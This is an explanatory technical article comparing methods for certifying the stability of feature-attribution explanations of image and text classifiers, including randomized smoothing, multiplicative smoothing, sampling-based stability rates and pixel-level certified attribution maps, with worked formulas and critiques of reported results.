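# Certifying explanations: smoothed classifiers compared with sampling any classifier

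## What an explanation certificate promises, and about which model

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph or a sentence to one of a fixed list of classes. Such a network gives no reason for its prediction, so researchers have developed many methods for explaining it afterwards. One popular family of methods produces feature attributions, which score each piece of the input (each patch of an image or word of a text) by how much it mattered to the prediction. An explanation certificate is a proven statement about such an explanation, namely that a stated property still holds under a defined set of changes to the input or to the explanation itself.

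### From scores to a mask

Attribution methods define "mattered" differently. Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of a result that the players produced together. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around the input and takes its scores from that model.

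The scores are real numbers, and researchers usually test them by turning them into a mask. They rank the features, keep a fixed share from the top, commonly 25%, and assign one to each feature they keep and zero to the rest. If x is the input image and α is the mask, the element-by-element product x ⊙ α is the same image with every unselected patch set to zero. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation consistent when the original classifier f gives this masked image the same class as the full one.

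This test is attractive because it needs no stand-in for the classifier. However, a zeroed patch is an artificial input, and some networks handle large blank areas much better than others.

A mask can pass the consistency test and still be fragile. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The network correctly classifies a photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle, and it gives the same answer when given only the patches selected by LIME. When three more patches of the same photograph are uncovered, the answer changes to "coral reef". In an example Xue and colleagues published two years earlier, adding a single patch of 28 by 28 pixels changed the classification from goldfish to axolotl.

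The complaint rests on the intuition that features which really explain a prediction should still support it when a little more of the input is revealed. That intuition has limits, because a patch that shows coral would be real evidence for "coral reef", and a classifier that gives it weight is not malfunctioning. But the flip shows that the selected patches do not determine the class by themselves, though a reader of the explanation would naturally assume they do.

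In their 2025 experiments, Jin and colleagues cut images of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The top 25% is 49 patches, which leaves 147 that somebody could add.

### Hard stability and the stability rate

Let the radius r be the largest number of patches that may join the explanation. The permitted additions form the set

Δᵣ(α) = {α′ ∈ {0,1}ⁿ : α′ ≥ α, |α′ − α| ≤ r},

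where n is the number of features. In words: every mask that keeps all the patches of α and switches on at most r others. The untouched mask α is a member too. The definition leaves out removals, and it leaves out changes to pixel values.

An explanation has hard stability at radius r if f(x ⊙ α′) and f(x ⊙ α) yield the same class for every α′ in Δᵣ(α). Xue and colleagues introduced this property as "incremental stability". A single counterexample rules it out, so the turtle explanation cannot be hard stable beyond radius 2, even if every other addition of three patches leaves the class unchanged.

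This definition compares two blanked images and does not use the full image. A mask can therefore be hard stable even when the classifier returns the wrong class from it, so consistency needs a separate check, which takes one further comparison. The definition also does not penalize long explanations. A mask that selects all 196 patches explains nothing, yet it is stable at every radius because there are no patches left to add.

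Checking hard stability by brute force means running the classifier on every member of Δᵣ(α). For 147 spare patches the counts are as follows.

| Radius r | Masks in Δᵣ(α) | Share that add exactly r patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 10,879 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 529,544 | 97.9% |
| 5 | 553,218,968 | 96.5% |
| 10 | about 1.02 × 10¹⁵ | 92.8% |

Brute force is practical for a radius of two or three patches but soon becomes impractical beyond that. At a thousand classifier calls a second, a single image takes about nine minutes at radius 3, more than six days at radius 5, and about 32,000 years at radius 10.

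Jin and colleagues proposed a more forgiving measure, the stability rate:

τᵣ = Pr[f(x ⊙ α′) gives the same class as f(x ⊙ α)], with α′ drawn uniformly from Δᵣ(α).

Soft stability measures robustness by the stability rate, which is the share of all permitted additions that leave the prediction unchanged. A rate of exactly 1 is hard stability, and anything lower means that at least one addition changes the predicted class. The rate can distinguish between explanations that both fail hard stability. In an example on DebugML, the researchers' blog, two masks for one image look much alike, one from LIME and one from SHAP, but their stability rates at radius 2 are 0.37 and 0.76. On a 196-patch grid, those rates would mean roughly 4,000 and 8,300 harmless additions out of 10,879.

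The last column of the table shows a side effect of drawing uniformly. Large additions far outnumber small ones, so the rate "up to" radius r is close to the rate at exactly r. A weakness that appears only when a single patch is added would therefore barely affect τ₁₀. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious variant, which computes a separate rate for each exact number of added patches and reports the lowest.

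### Randomized smoothing, and the classifier it certifies

The problem of having too many changes to check arose in research on adversarial robustness before it arose in research on explanations. In adversarial robustness, an opponent makes small changes to pixel values to cause the classifier to err, and there are infinitely many such changes. One approach is to certify an averaged version of the classifier instead of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for this technique, which others had already proposed.

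Take any base classifier f and an input x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f is most likely to return on such copies. Now suppose that this leading class comes up with probability at least p₁, and that every other class comes up with probability at most p₂. Then g returns the same class for every altered image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

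R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius comes to 0.64. For scale, an alteration of length 1.0 could shift a hundred pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8.

The argument relies on the fact that a small alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a short way, so the new cloud covers much of the old one. Among all base classifiers with the observed vote shares, Cohen and colleagues find the one whose majority class would lose the most votes in the move. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the alteration. R is the distance up to which even this worst case keeps its majority. No larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone, because beyond R some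 base classifier with the same shares would lose its majority.

An actual network may not be the worst case, so a radius of this kind is a lower limit on robustness, and there may be no class-changing alteration just outside it. When the researchers attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found such an alteration within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.

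Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on that class's probability. It then takes p₂ to be one minus that bound, and abstains if the bound is not above one half. The procedure took 110 seconds for one ImageNet image.

The guarantee applies to g. Its formula does not use f(x), the prediction on the clean image, and f may well misclassify an altered image inside the radius even though the majority prediction over that image's noisy copies stays the same. Linear classifiers are an exception, because for them g and f coincide. The theorem holds for any f, but there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify noisy ones well, so the researchers trained the base classifier in these experiments on images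 with added noise. Somebody who has deployed an ordinary network and wants a certificate for it would have to replace it, and heavier noise reduces accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was both right and certified at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was both right and certified at radius 3.0.

Methods for certifying explanations differ in which model their guarantee covers. Xue and colleagues devised multiplicative smoothing (MuS) to certify hard stability. It averages a classifier's outputs over randomly blanked patches, while Cohen and colleagues average over Gaussian noise, and in both cases the guarantee covers the averaged classifier. The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) of Jin and colleagues estimates the stability rate of the original classifier f by testing random additions to the explanation.

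### The object of the certificate

"Stability" has several meanings in this literature, so what a proof of stability establishes depends on the definition used. Most of the definitions collected in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) require similar inputs to receive similar explanations. The paper's survey separates these from the approach that alters the mask and observes the prediction.

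Hard and soft stability concern the prediction made from the explanation. The certificate covers the class that the classifier returns as the mask grows and the image stays fixed.

Other certificates concern whether an attribution map still highlights the same places when the method is rerun on a slightly altered image, with no mask involved. Changes too small to notice can completely alter the map while the predicted class stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels against such changes as reliably important, reliably unimportant, or neither. A taxonomy of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still lists certified bounds on how much a map changes as a direction for research, although Anani and colleagues trace bounds on the similarity of whole maps back to 2019.

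A certificate may also concern an explanation's fidelity, meaning how well an explanation computed for one input describes the classifier's behaviour on neighbouring inputs. If the explanation is a list of weights, one can check this by multiplying the weights by a neighbour's features and comparing the result with the classifier's actual output. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box around an input inside which this agreement stays above a chosen threshold. A user could then reuse one explanation for many inputs in the box instead of computing new ones.

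None of these properties implies the others. An attribution method that returned the same map for every image would pass any test of map stability, but adding a single patch could still flip the prediction from its top 49 patches. Conversely, a hard-stable mask for the turtle photograph would not guarantee that LIME would select the same patches if the photograph were slightly brighter.

### Every change, most changes, and confidence

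Certificates also differ in how many of the changes in the set they cover. Hard stability and the Gaussian radius cover every change, including the worst one an opponent could find, while a stability rate covers most of them. If τ₃ is 0.95 in the 196-patch example, about 26,500 of the 529,544 additions still flip the class, and the rate does not identify which ones. Jin and colleagues concede that certificates of their type may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings, because they are statistical and do not hold against an adversary.

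Confidence is how reliably a procedure avoids false certificates when it computes them from random samples. It is easily confused with the stability rate because both are probabilities. The permitted failure probability is written δ, and the confidence is 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues set δ at 0.001. Each radius they report is a claim about every alteration inside it, and the procedure has at most one chance in a thousand of reporting a radius that is too large. Over a thousand images, that allows one false certificate on average.

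A guarantee can cover every change or most changes, and either kind can be deterministic or hold with a stated confidence. MuS gives a deterministic guarantee about every addition up to its radius, because Xue and colleagues designed the random blanking so that 64 classifier calls compute the average exactly. Gaussian smoothing covers every change with confidence 1 − δ. SCA estimates the share of harmless additions to within an error tolerance ε, also with confidence 1 − δ. A guarantee about most changes can be deterministic too, since running the classifier on all 10,879 masks at radius 2 gives the exact stability rate.

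### Three questions for each method

A certificate's practical value depends on what access to the classifier it requires, how many classifier calls it needs, and what it rules out.

For Gaussian smoothing, certification requires only the ability to query the base classifier, but good accuracy required retraining it on noisy images. Certifying one image takes 100,100 calls. Ordinary predictions also take many calls, because g classifies each image by a vote over noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and g abstained 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it abstained 1% of the time. The certificate establishes with 99.9% confidence that no alteration shorter than R changes the class g returns, but it does not cover which patches explain that class.

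## Multiplicative smoothing: a worst-case guarantee for an averaged classifier

A prediction flips when one class's score overtakes another's, so limiting how far scores can move also limits flips. Ordinary networks have no useful limit of this kind. In the goldfish example of Xue and colleagues, the Vision Transformer gave the masked image a goldfish score of 95.86% and an axolotl score of 1.62%. Adding one more patch to the explanation lowered the goldfish score to 30.24% and raised the axolotl score to 55.14%. In a second example, a single patch of a chest X-ray raised another network's pneumonia score from 29.56% to 50.05%.

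Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) turns any such network into a second classifier whose class scores each change by at most λ when one patch enters or leaves the mask. The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. A function with this property is called λ-Lipschitz. At λ = 1/8, one patch could have lowered the goldfish score by at most 12.5 percentage points, whereas the original network's score fell by 65.6.

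As before, f is the base classifier and g is the smoothed one. Both now return a score between 0 and 1 for every class, and each classifier's scores for an image sum to 1.

### Why additive noise does not suit masks

Randomized smoothing adds noise to pixel values, and its radius is a Euclidean distance between images. Uncovering a patch moves an image a long way by this measure. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours has 2,352 values. If the patch is a uniform mid-grey (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), uncovering it moves the image by 0.5 × √2352, or about 24. Even the radius of 3.0 that Cohen and colleagues certified for some ImageNet images is far too small to allow for uncovering one ordinary patch.

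One could instead add the noise to the mask, so that the distance between two masks depends on how many patches they differ in. The smoothed score would be the average of f(x ⊙ (α + s)) over random noise s. Xue and colleagues show that this version fails for another reason. A hidden patch has a mask entry of 0. Noise of 0.3 raises that entry to 0.3, and multiplying by the image then gives the base classifier a copy of the patch at 30% brightness, even though the mask was meant to hide it.

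This leak breaks masking equivalence, a property the proof depends on. Masking equivalence means that two ways of smoothing a masked image always give the same scores. The first adds noise to the mask α and applies the noisy mask to the full image. The second blanks the patches and then smooths the resulting image, starting from a mask of all ones. When the scores always match, a proof about changes to the mask also covers predictions on masked images, which is what hard stability concerns. With additive noise, the first method leaves a faint copy of the hidden patch, while the second leaves the patch black because 0 × 1.3 is 0. A base classifier that outputs "coral reef" at any trace of coral could score 1 with the first method and 0 with the second. One such counterexample is enough to invalidate a guarantee meant to hold for every classifier.

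MuS multiplies where the other method adds. The noise s is itself a mask of ones and zeros, and each entry is 1 with probability λ, the keep probability. The smoothed classifier is

g(x ⊙ α) = average of f(x ⊙ α ⊙ s) over the random masks s.

Multiplying a hidden patch by its mask entry of 0 gives 0, so none of the patch's content reaches the classifier. The order of the multiplications doesn't matter, so the two routes give the same result for every classifier, image and mask.

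Xue and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise empirically, this time applying the additive noise to pixel values. For each of 250 ImageNet images, they took the top 25% of patches by SHAP score and tried adding each remaining patch on its own. The explanation was stable under all of these additions more often with MuS than with additive smoothing. By their description, both methods smoothed the same Vision Transformers, which had been fine-tuned on masked images, so the set-up favoured MuS.

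### Why one patch moves a score by at most λ

The proof compares the smoothed scores for an explanation α and a larger mask α′ that adds d patches to α by applying the same random mask s to both images.

1. If s blanks all d added patches, the two images that reach f are identical. The scores are then identical too, and the difference is zero.
2. The random mask keeps any given added patch with probability λ. The probability that it keeps at least one of the d patches is therefore at most dλ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.
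3. If s does keep an added patch, f may respond in any way at all. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so no score can change by more than 1.
4. Averaged over all random masks, the change in any class score is at most dλ × 1, which is dλ.

The argument uses only the range of f's scores, so it applies whatever f's architecture or training. The same bound holds whether patches are added to the explanation, removed from it, or replaced (each replacement counts as two changes), so MuS proves somewhat more than hard stability requires. The second step requires only that the random mask keep each patch with probability λ, and the mask need not treat patches independently.

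The third step makes the bound pessimistic because it allows for a complete change in f's output every time an added patch survives the blanking. The patch in the goldfish image came fairly close to having that effect, but a patch of plain background will often have almost none, and the proof allots λ to each.

### The radius and its ceiling

Let g_A be the highest class score that the smoothed classifier gives the explanation-masked image, and g_B the second highest. Each added patch can lower g_A by at most λ and raise g_B by at most λ, so the gap between them closes by at most 2λ. The leading class keeps its lead for up to

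r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ)

added patches, rounded down to a whole number. Xue, in *CIS 7000 Lecture 20 Part 2*, puts the same theorem the other way round, as a test for a chosen radius: up to r patches are safe if the gap is at least 2λr.

Suppose the two scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.7. At λ = 1/4 the formula gives 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, which certifies one patch. At λ = 1/8 it gives 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8, which certifies two.

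Keeping the scores fixed in this comparison favors the heavier smoothing. At λ = 1/8 the base classifier receives half as many patches as at λ = 1/4, so its confidence in the class will usually be lower. If the gap shrank from 0.7 to 0.35, the formula would give 1.4 again, and the extra blanking would not improve the guarantee.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most 1 and the radius is at most 1/(2λ). If λ is above 1/2, the radius is always less than one patch, so no useful certificate is possible. At exactly 1/2, the radius reaches one patch only if g gives one class a score of 1 and every other class 0. The table below applies the formula to an image cut into 64 patches, 16 of which form the explanation.

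| Keep probability λ | Average number of patches left from the explanation | Average number left from the full image | Gap needed per certified patch | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 32 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 6 | 24 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 8 | 0.250 | 4 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 8 |

A radius of four patches thus requires λ to be 1/8 or less, and at 1/8 the base classifier has to recognize the object with near certainty from an average of two patches out of 64. The central difficulty of the method is that heavier blanking raises the largest radius it can certify but also removes the evidence needed for a large gap.

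A better analysis of the same scores could not raise the ceiling, as a worst case shows. Suppose f returns class A with certainty when no added patch is visible and class B with certainty otherwise, and that no random mask keeps more than one added patch. Each added patch then shifts exactly λ of the average from A to B, so the classes tie after 1/(2λ) patches. If the blanking were independent, some masks would keep several added patches at once, and the shift would be a little smaller. For four patches at λ = 1/8, it would be 41% instead of 50%, which would allow a ceiling of five patches instead of four. The blanking in MuS is not independent, which loses this gain but allows the average to be computed exactly.

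The formula does not contain n, the total number of features, so a ceiling of four means four features whether the image has 64 or 150,528, the number of colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A radius of four colour values would be worthless, so Xue and colleagues treat each square of 28 by 28 pixels as one feature, which makes four features 6.25% of the image. On the finer grid of 196 patches, four features would be only 2%, so a percentage radius for MuS means little without the patch size.

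### An exact average from a small set of masks

The smoothed score is an average over every possible random mask. If each patch is kept or dropped independently, an image of 64 patches has 2⁶⁴ possible masks, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An image already reduced to 16 patches still has 65,536 distinct masked versions. One could estimate the average from a random sample, as Cohen and colleagues do for Gaussian noise, but the guarantee would then hold only with a stated confidence.

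Because the proof tolerates any dependence between patches, Xue and colleagues can choose a form of blanking with very few masks. They adapt a construction that Levine and Feizi published in 2021 for another kind of noise. Picture a circle with a circumference of 1. Each patch i has a fixed position vᵢ on the circle, a multiple of 1/q, and the list of these positions is called the seed. A single random shift moves all the patches round the circle by the same distance, and the mask keeps the patches that land in the first λ of the circumference. In symbols,

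tᵢ = (vᵢ + shift) mod 1, and the mask keeps patch i if tᵢ ≤ λ.

The shift takes q equally likely values, 1/(2q), 3/(2q), …, (2q − 1)/(2q). So there are only q masks, and q calls to f give the average exactly. The keep probability must be a multiple of 1/q.

With q = 4, λ = 1/2, three patches and the seed (0, 1/4, 1/2), the whole procedure fits into four lines.

| Shift | Position of patch 1 | Position of patch 2 | Position of patch 3 | Mask |
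|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | (0, 1, 1) |

Every patch appears in two of the four masks, so each is kept with probability 1/2, as the theorem requires. Independent blanking would have needed all eight possible masks of the three patches. The saving grows quickly with the number of patches, and for 64 patches, 64 structured masks replace all 2⁶⁴ possible masks.

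The four masks never show patches 1 and 3 together. This does not affect the proof, but g could miss a class if the evidence for it lay in the combination of those two patches. In the extreme case, the seed puts every patch at the same position, and the base classifier receives the whole image in a share λ of the calls and a blank image in the rest. Each patch still survives with probability λ and the theorem still holds, but at λ = 1/8, seven-eighths of the average is the network's response to a blank image. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky seed is possible but report that they had not encountered one in their experiments.

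They tried q at 16, 32, 64 and 128. More masks generally gave better results but required proportionately more classifier calls. They used 64 for most experiments and found that 16 also worked well. The number of calls does not depend on the radius, since the same two scores determine whether the certificate extends to one patch or to four.

### Fine-tuning and its effect on accuracy

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on complete photographs may do badly when most of the picture is black. Xue and colleagues therefore took three existing networks and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on masked inputs. Two of them, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its prediction from small local filters. The third, RoBERTa, is a transformer for text, and it classified the sentiment of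 tweets from the TweetEval collection. The features of a tweet are tokens (words or pieces of words), so their number varies from input to input.

The researchers fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the training data, although the code that Xue, Alur and Wong released gives an example with two. They repeated this for each of five settings of λ (1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2 and 1, where 1 means no blanking), which produced 15 networks. Each training input appeared under two random maskings, one set by λ and the other by λ/2. They included the second because a smoothed classifier that evaluates an explanation works on an image masked twice, once by the explanation and once by the noise. The paper describes λ and λ/2 as the shares of features set to zero, although everywhere else λ is the share kept. It probably means the shares kept here too, because otherwise the setting λ = 1 would have trained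 a network on blank images.

The certificate thus applies to a different model from the original network, because fine-tuning changes the weights and smoothing then replaces the output with an average over 64 masked copies of the input. Changing λ requires another round of fine-tuning to maintain accuracy. The explanation should also be of the smoothed model. In Xue's lecture, the attribution method runs on the smoothed classifier, and each prediction it uses takes q calls to the base network.

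Xue and colleagues measured accuracy on 2,000 inputs for each architecture and found that it fell as λ fell, most sharply for ResNet50. The Vision Transformer and RoBERTa lost less accuracy under the blanking, and the researchers suspect that the transformer architecture is the reason. They cite earlier work that found Vision Transformers can stay accurate when only a fraction of the image is present. Their own experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it compares one convolutional network with two transformers, one of which does a different task. They also expect that other training methods could improve all three models.

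The 2023 paper concludes that the loss of accuracy is small. In 2025, Jin and colleagues, including Xue and Wong, described existing certificates as often conservative and dependent on heavy smoothing, and the accuracy figures from their experiment are relevant to that criticism. The two judgements are easier to reconcile when λ is taken into account. Light blanking reduces accuracy least, but at λ = 1/2 the certificate can cover at most one patch. Accuracy suffers most at the settings that allow a radius of four or eight patches.

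### Certified radii and attacked radii

To measure how large the certificates are in practice, the researchers tested the Vision Transformer on 2,000 ImageNet images, with the top 25% of patches by SHAP score as each image's explanation. DebugML reports that at λ = 1/8, about 20% of the images had an explanation that was both consistent and certified to a radius of at least 1% of the image. Consistency is judged by the classes that the smoothed classifier returns.

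One patch is 1.6% of the image, so the share of images with a certificate for at least one whole patch is 20% or less, depending on whether the plotted radii were rounded down. For about four images in five, either the method could not guarantee that the class survives one more patch, or the explanation did not yield the class of the full image. More images reach the same radius without the consistency requirement. DebugML presents the figure as a success, arguing that no comparable guarantees for general attribution methods existed before and that SHAP was not designed to produce stable explanations. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how new the result is, and a certificate that most images lack is of limited practical use.

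Xue and colleagues obtained larger radii for a related property, decremental stability. An explanation has decremental stability at radius r if the class it yields is also the class of the full image with any r or fewer of the other patches removed. The formula is the same, except that g_A and g_B are the scores for the full image. At λ = 1/8, the base classifier then sees eight patches on average instead of two, which tends to widen the gap between the scores. However, the scores for the full image do not depend on the explanation, so every consistent explanation of that image has the same radius. The radius therefore reflects the classifier more than the patches an attribution method selected.

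In principle, the two guarantees could together cover every possible extension of an explanation. If an explanation has 16 patches and 48 remain, this would require one certificate for adding any 24 of the 48 to the explanation and another for removing any 24 of them from the full image. But a radius of 24 requires λ to be at most 1/48, and at that setting the explanation would retain a third of a patch on average.

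The researchers also attacked the smoothed classifiers to compare the certified radii with the robustness observed in practice. They ran a standard black-box attack, which searches for a class-changing alteration using only queries, on 250 inputs. Because the search is slow, they used fewer masks than for the certificates (q = 16, according to the main text). The attack often found no such alteration within a radius of half the input, which is 32 patches for an image, while the certified radius at λ = 1/8 can never exceed four.

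Surviving an attack doesn't prove stability, because a better search might have found an addition that changes the class. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the one estimated by the attack. Part of the large gap between four patches and 32 comes from the method, because the formula could not certify a fifth patch even if no addition of 32 patches changed the class.

The researchers also tested which attribution method suits the certificates best. For each of 250 inputs per network, they started from an empty mask and switched on features in order of their attribution scores until the explanation was consistent and both radii were at least one. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and the simplest gradient-based method the most. The researchers do not consider the result decisive because many of the curves lay close together, especially for the two image networks.

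### Hard stability without smoothing

Xue and colleagues, discussing why the certified radii are so conservative, say that stability need not be tied to smoothing, but add that "we are currently not aware of other viable approaches". That was fair for large radii in 2023, but it is too strong for the radii MuS can reach on a 64-patch grid, where exhaustive checking is an alternative. An explanation of 16 patches leaves 48 to add, so checking the explanation and each one-patch addition takes 49 calls to the original classifier, fewer than the 64 that MuS needs for its average. The exhaustive check takes 1,177 calls at radius 2, 18,473 at radius 3 and 213,053 at radius 4, the maximum at λ = 1/8. Xue and colleagues used this check at radius 1 when they compared MuS with additive smoothing.

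The exhaustive check also has the advantage that its result applies to the unmodified network, but it cannot improve that network. If one patch changes the prediction from goldfish to axolotl, the check reports the change, while MuS supplies a different classifier whose scores respond less to any single patch. This is a reason to use MuS even at small radii, for anyone who can replace the model and accept the loss of accuracy.

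On slides for their 2025 paper, Jin and colleagues claim that hard stability "can only certify smoothed classifiers". This too holds only where exhaustive checking is infeasible. They avoided the restriction by weakening the guarantee. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xue's doctoral dissertation (2025), presents the resulting Stability Certification Algorithm as an extension of the work on MuS. The later work still uses mild smoothing, which Jin and colleagues report gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability than the heavy blanking that MuS needs for its worst-case certificates.

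## Smoothing the attribution map and leaving the classifier alone

Gaussian smoothing and MuS both replace a deployed classifier with an average of its outputs. A user can instead keep the classifier and average its explanations, by running an attribution method on many noisy copies of one image and averaging the resulting maps. The network's weights and predictions stay the same, so this smoothing does not reduce accuracy.

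The guarantee also differs in that it covers only the attribution map. It limits how far the map can shift when somebody slightly alters the photograph, but f may still change its prediction inside the certified radius.

Smoothing a classifier still involves a trade-off when the classifier is designed to be interpretable. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tests concept bottleneck networks, which predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the class. Randomly flipping the concepts more often can enlarge the certified radius but make the smoothed predictions less accurate.

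### Votes on every pixel

Anani and colleagues certify an attribution map pixel by pixel, using a procedure that works with any attribution method.

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, mark the top K% with a one and mark the rest with a zero. The paper uses values of K between 5 and 50. This step discards the size of the scores, so the guarantee concerns only whether a pixel ranks near the top.
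2. Treat this binary map as the output of a segmentation model. Such a model assigns a class to every pixel, for example "road" or "pedestrian". Here the two classes are "important" and "unimportant".
3. Add Gaussian noise to the image, compute the attribution map of the noisy copy, and turn it into ones and zeros. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Count the votes for each pixel. Certify the pixel as important if the votes show that it would get a one in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant if the same holds for zeros, and otherwise abstain.

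The binary map looks like the mask α of the earlier sections, but nobody feeds it to the classifier.

The second step lets Anani and colleagues reuse an existing proof. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the theorem of Cohen and colleagues from one prediction per image to one per pixel. Anani and colleagues had already built on this extension for ordinary segmentation in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

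Abstention is what makes the extension practical. If the whole map counted as a single output, two noisy maps would almost never agree on every pixel, and no output would win a majority. If each pixel had its own radius and the map took the smallest, one unstable pixel could ruin the certificate for all the others. Fischer and colleagues leave the unstable pixels out and give all the rest the same radius,

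R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75),

where 0.75 is the required share of votes. The default noise level of σ = 0.15 gives R = 0.10.

This is a small radius. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 can shift at most 650 of the image's 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each.

Fischer and colleagues prove that a pixel certified as important cannot become certifiably unimportant inside the radius R. The wording of their theorem suggests slightly more, that the pixel would receive the same result anywhere inside that radius. However, if a pixel gets a one in 76% of noisy copies, an alteration just short of R could lower that share to 51%. The pixel would keep its majority, but a new run on the altered image would abstain.

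### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

Each pixel's verdict is based on a sample of votes, so it can be wrong. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 verdicts. If each had a failure probability of 0.001, a single map could contain about 50 false certificates on average.

Fischer and colleagues treat each verdict as a statistical test. They ask how likely so many votes would be if the true share were only 75%, and certify the pixel when that probability (the p-value) is low enough. For one pixel tested alone at a failure probability of 0.001, 89 votes out of 100 are enough. The simplest way to extend the guarantee to the whole map is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability by the number of tests. Each pixel must then reach a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which takes 96 votes out of 100. The 99.9% confidence then applies to all the certified pixels in the map together.

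The stricter requirement leads to many unnecessary abstentions. A pixel with a true share of 90%, well above the 75% threshold, reaches the required 96 votes only about 2% of the time. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and relaxes the requirement a little each time a pixel passes. In their tests, its advantage over Bonferroni grew with the number of pixels. With 100 votes per pixel, it helps little, because the requirement drops from 96 votes to 95 only when all but about 8,500 pixels have passed.

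The number of votes also limits the radius. Raising the required share from 75% to 95% would increase R from 0.10 to 0.25. But a pixel whose true share is exactly 95% gets all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the allowed failure probability of 0.1%, so no pixel can pass, even without a correction for multiple tests. Anani and colleagues found that at 95% the certified share fell to zero for every method. With the Bonferroni correction, it would take 346 unanimous votes to certify one pixel.

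Every vote requires a complete attribution map. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but requires access to the network's internals. RISE, a method that blanks random parts of the image and records how the output changes, only needs to query the classifier. In these experiments it used 6,000 masked copies per map, so 100 votes took 600,000 classifier calls.

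### Which maps the procedure could certify

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, VGG-11 and a Vision Transformer). Five of the methods, including plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), trace the output back through the network. Another five, including Grad-CAM, combine the network's internal feature maps. The remaining two, RISE and occlusion, hide parts of the image. The researchers computed each map at the input pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, then enlarged the coarse maps from that layer to the size of the image. LRP and one other method were not available for the transformer.

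All 100 images were photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. Less clear-cut photographs might give less stable maps.

The first score is the share of pixels that receive a certificate. At the input level, RISE had the highest share and LRP came second, while most other methods that trace the output back through the network had almost no certified pixels. Nearly all methods had a higher share at the last layer. For most methods, the share fell as the noise and the radius grew.

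A high share can be misleading, because a constant map passes any test of stability. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation kept their high shares at every radius because they produced nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the noise.

The second score therefore measures localisation. The researchers arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and asked for an explanation of one class. The score is the proportion of pixels certified as important that lie in the correct quarter, so a random map scores about 25%. LRP, RISE and occlusion had nearly perfect scores at K = 10%. Scores were lower at K = 50%, partly because half the grid is twice the size of the correct quarter. A map can then score much above 50% only if the procedure abstains on many pixels outside that quarter.

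This score ignores abstentions, which creates the opposite problem. Plain gradients and integrated gradients localised very well at the input level on several networks, but the procedure certified almost none of their pixels. The researchers conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance, which seems reasonable because they do well on both scores.

### An earlier bound on how far a map can turn

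Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, sought a guarantee for the map as a whole. Write e(x) for the raw attribution map of image x. They average it over a ball of radius ρ around the image:

h(x) = average of e(x + s), with s drawn uniformly from the ball.

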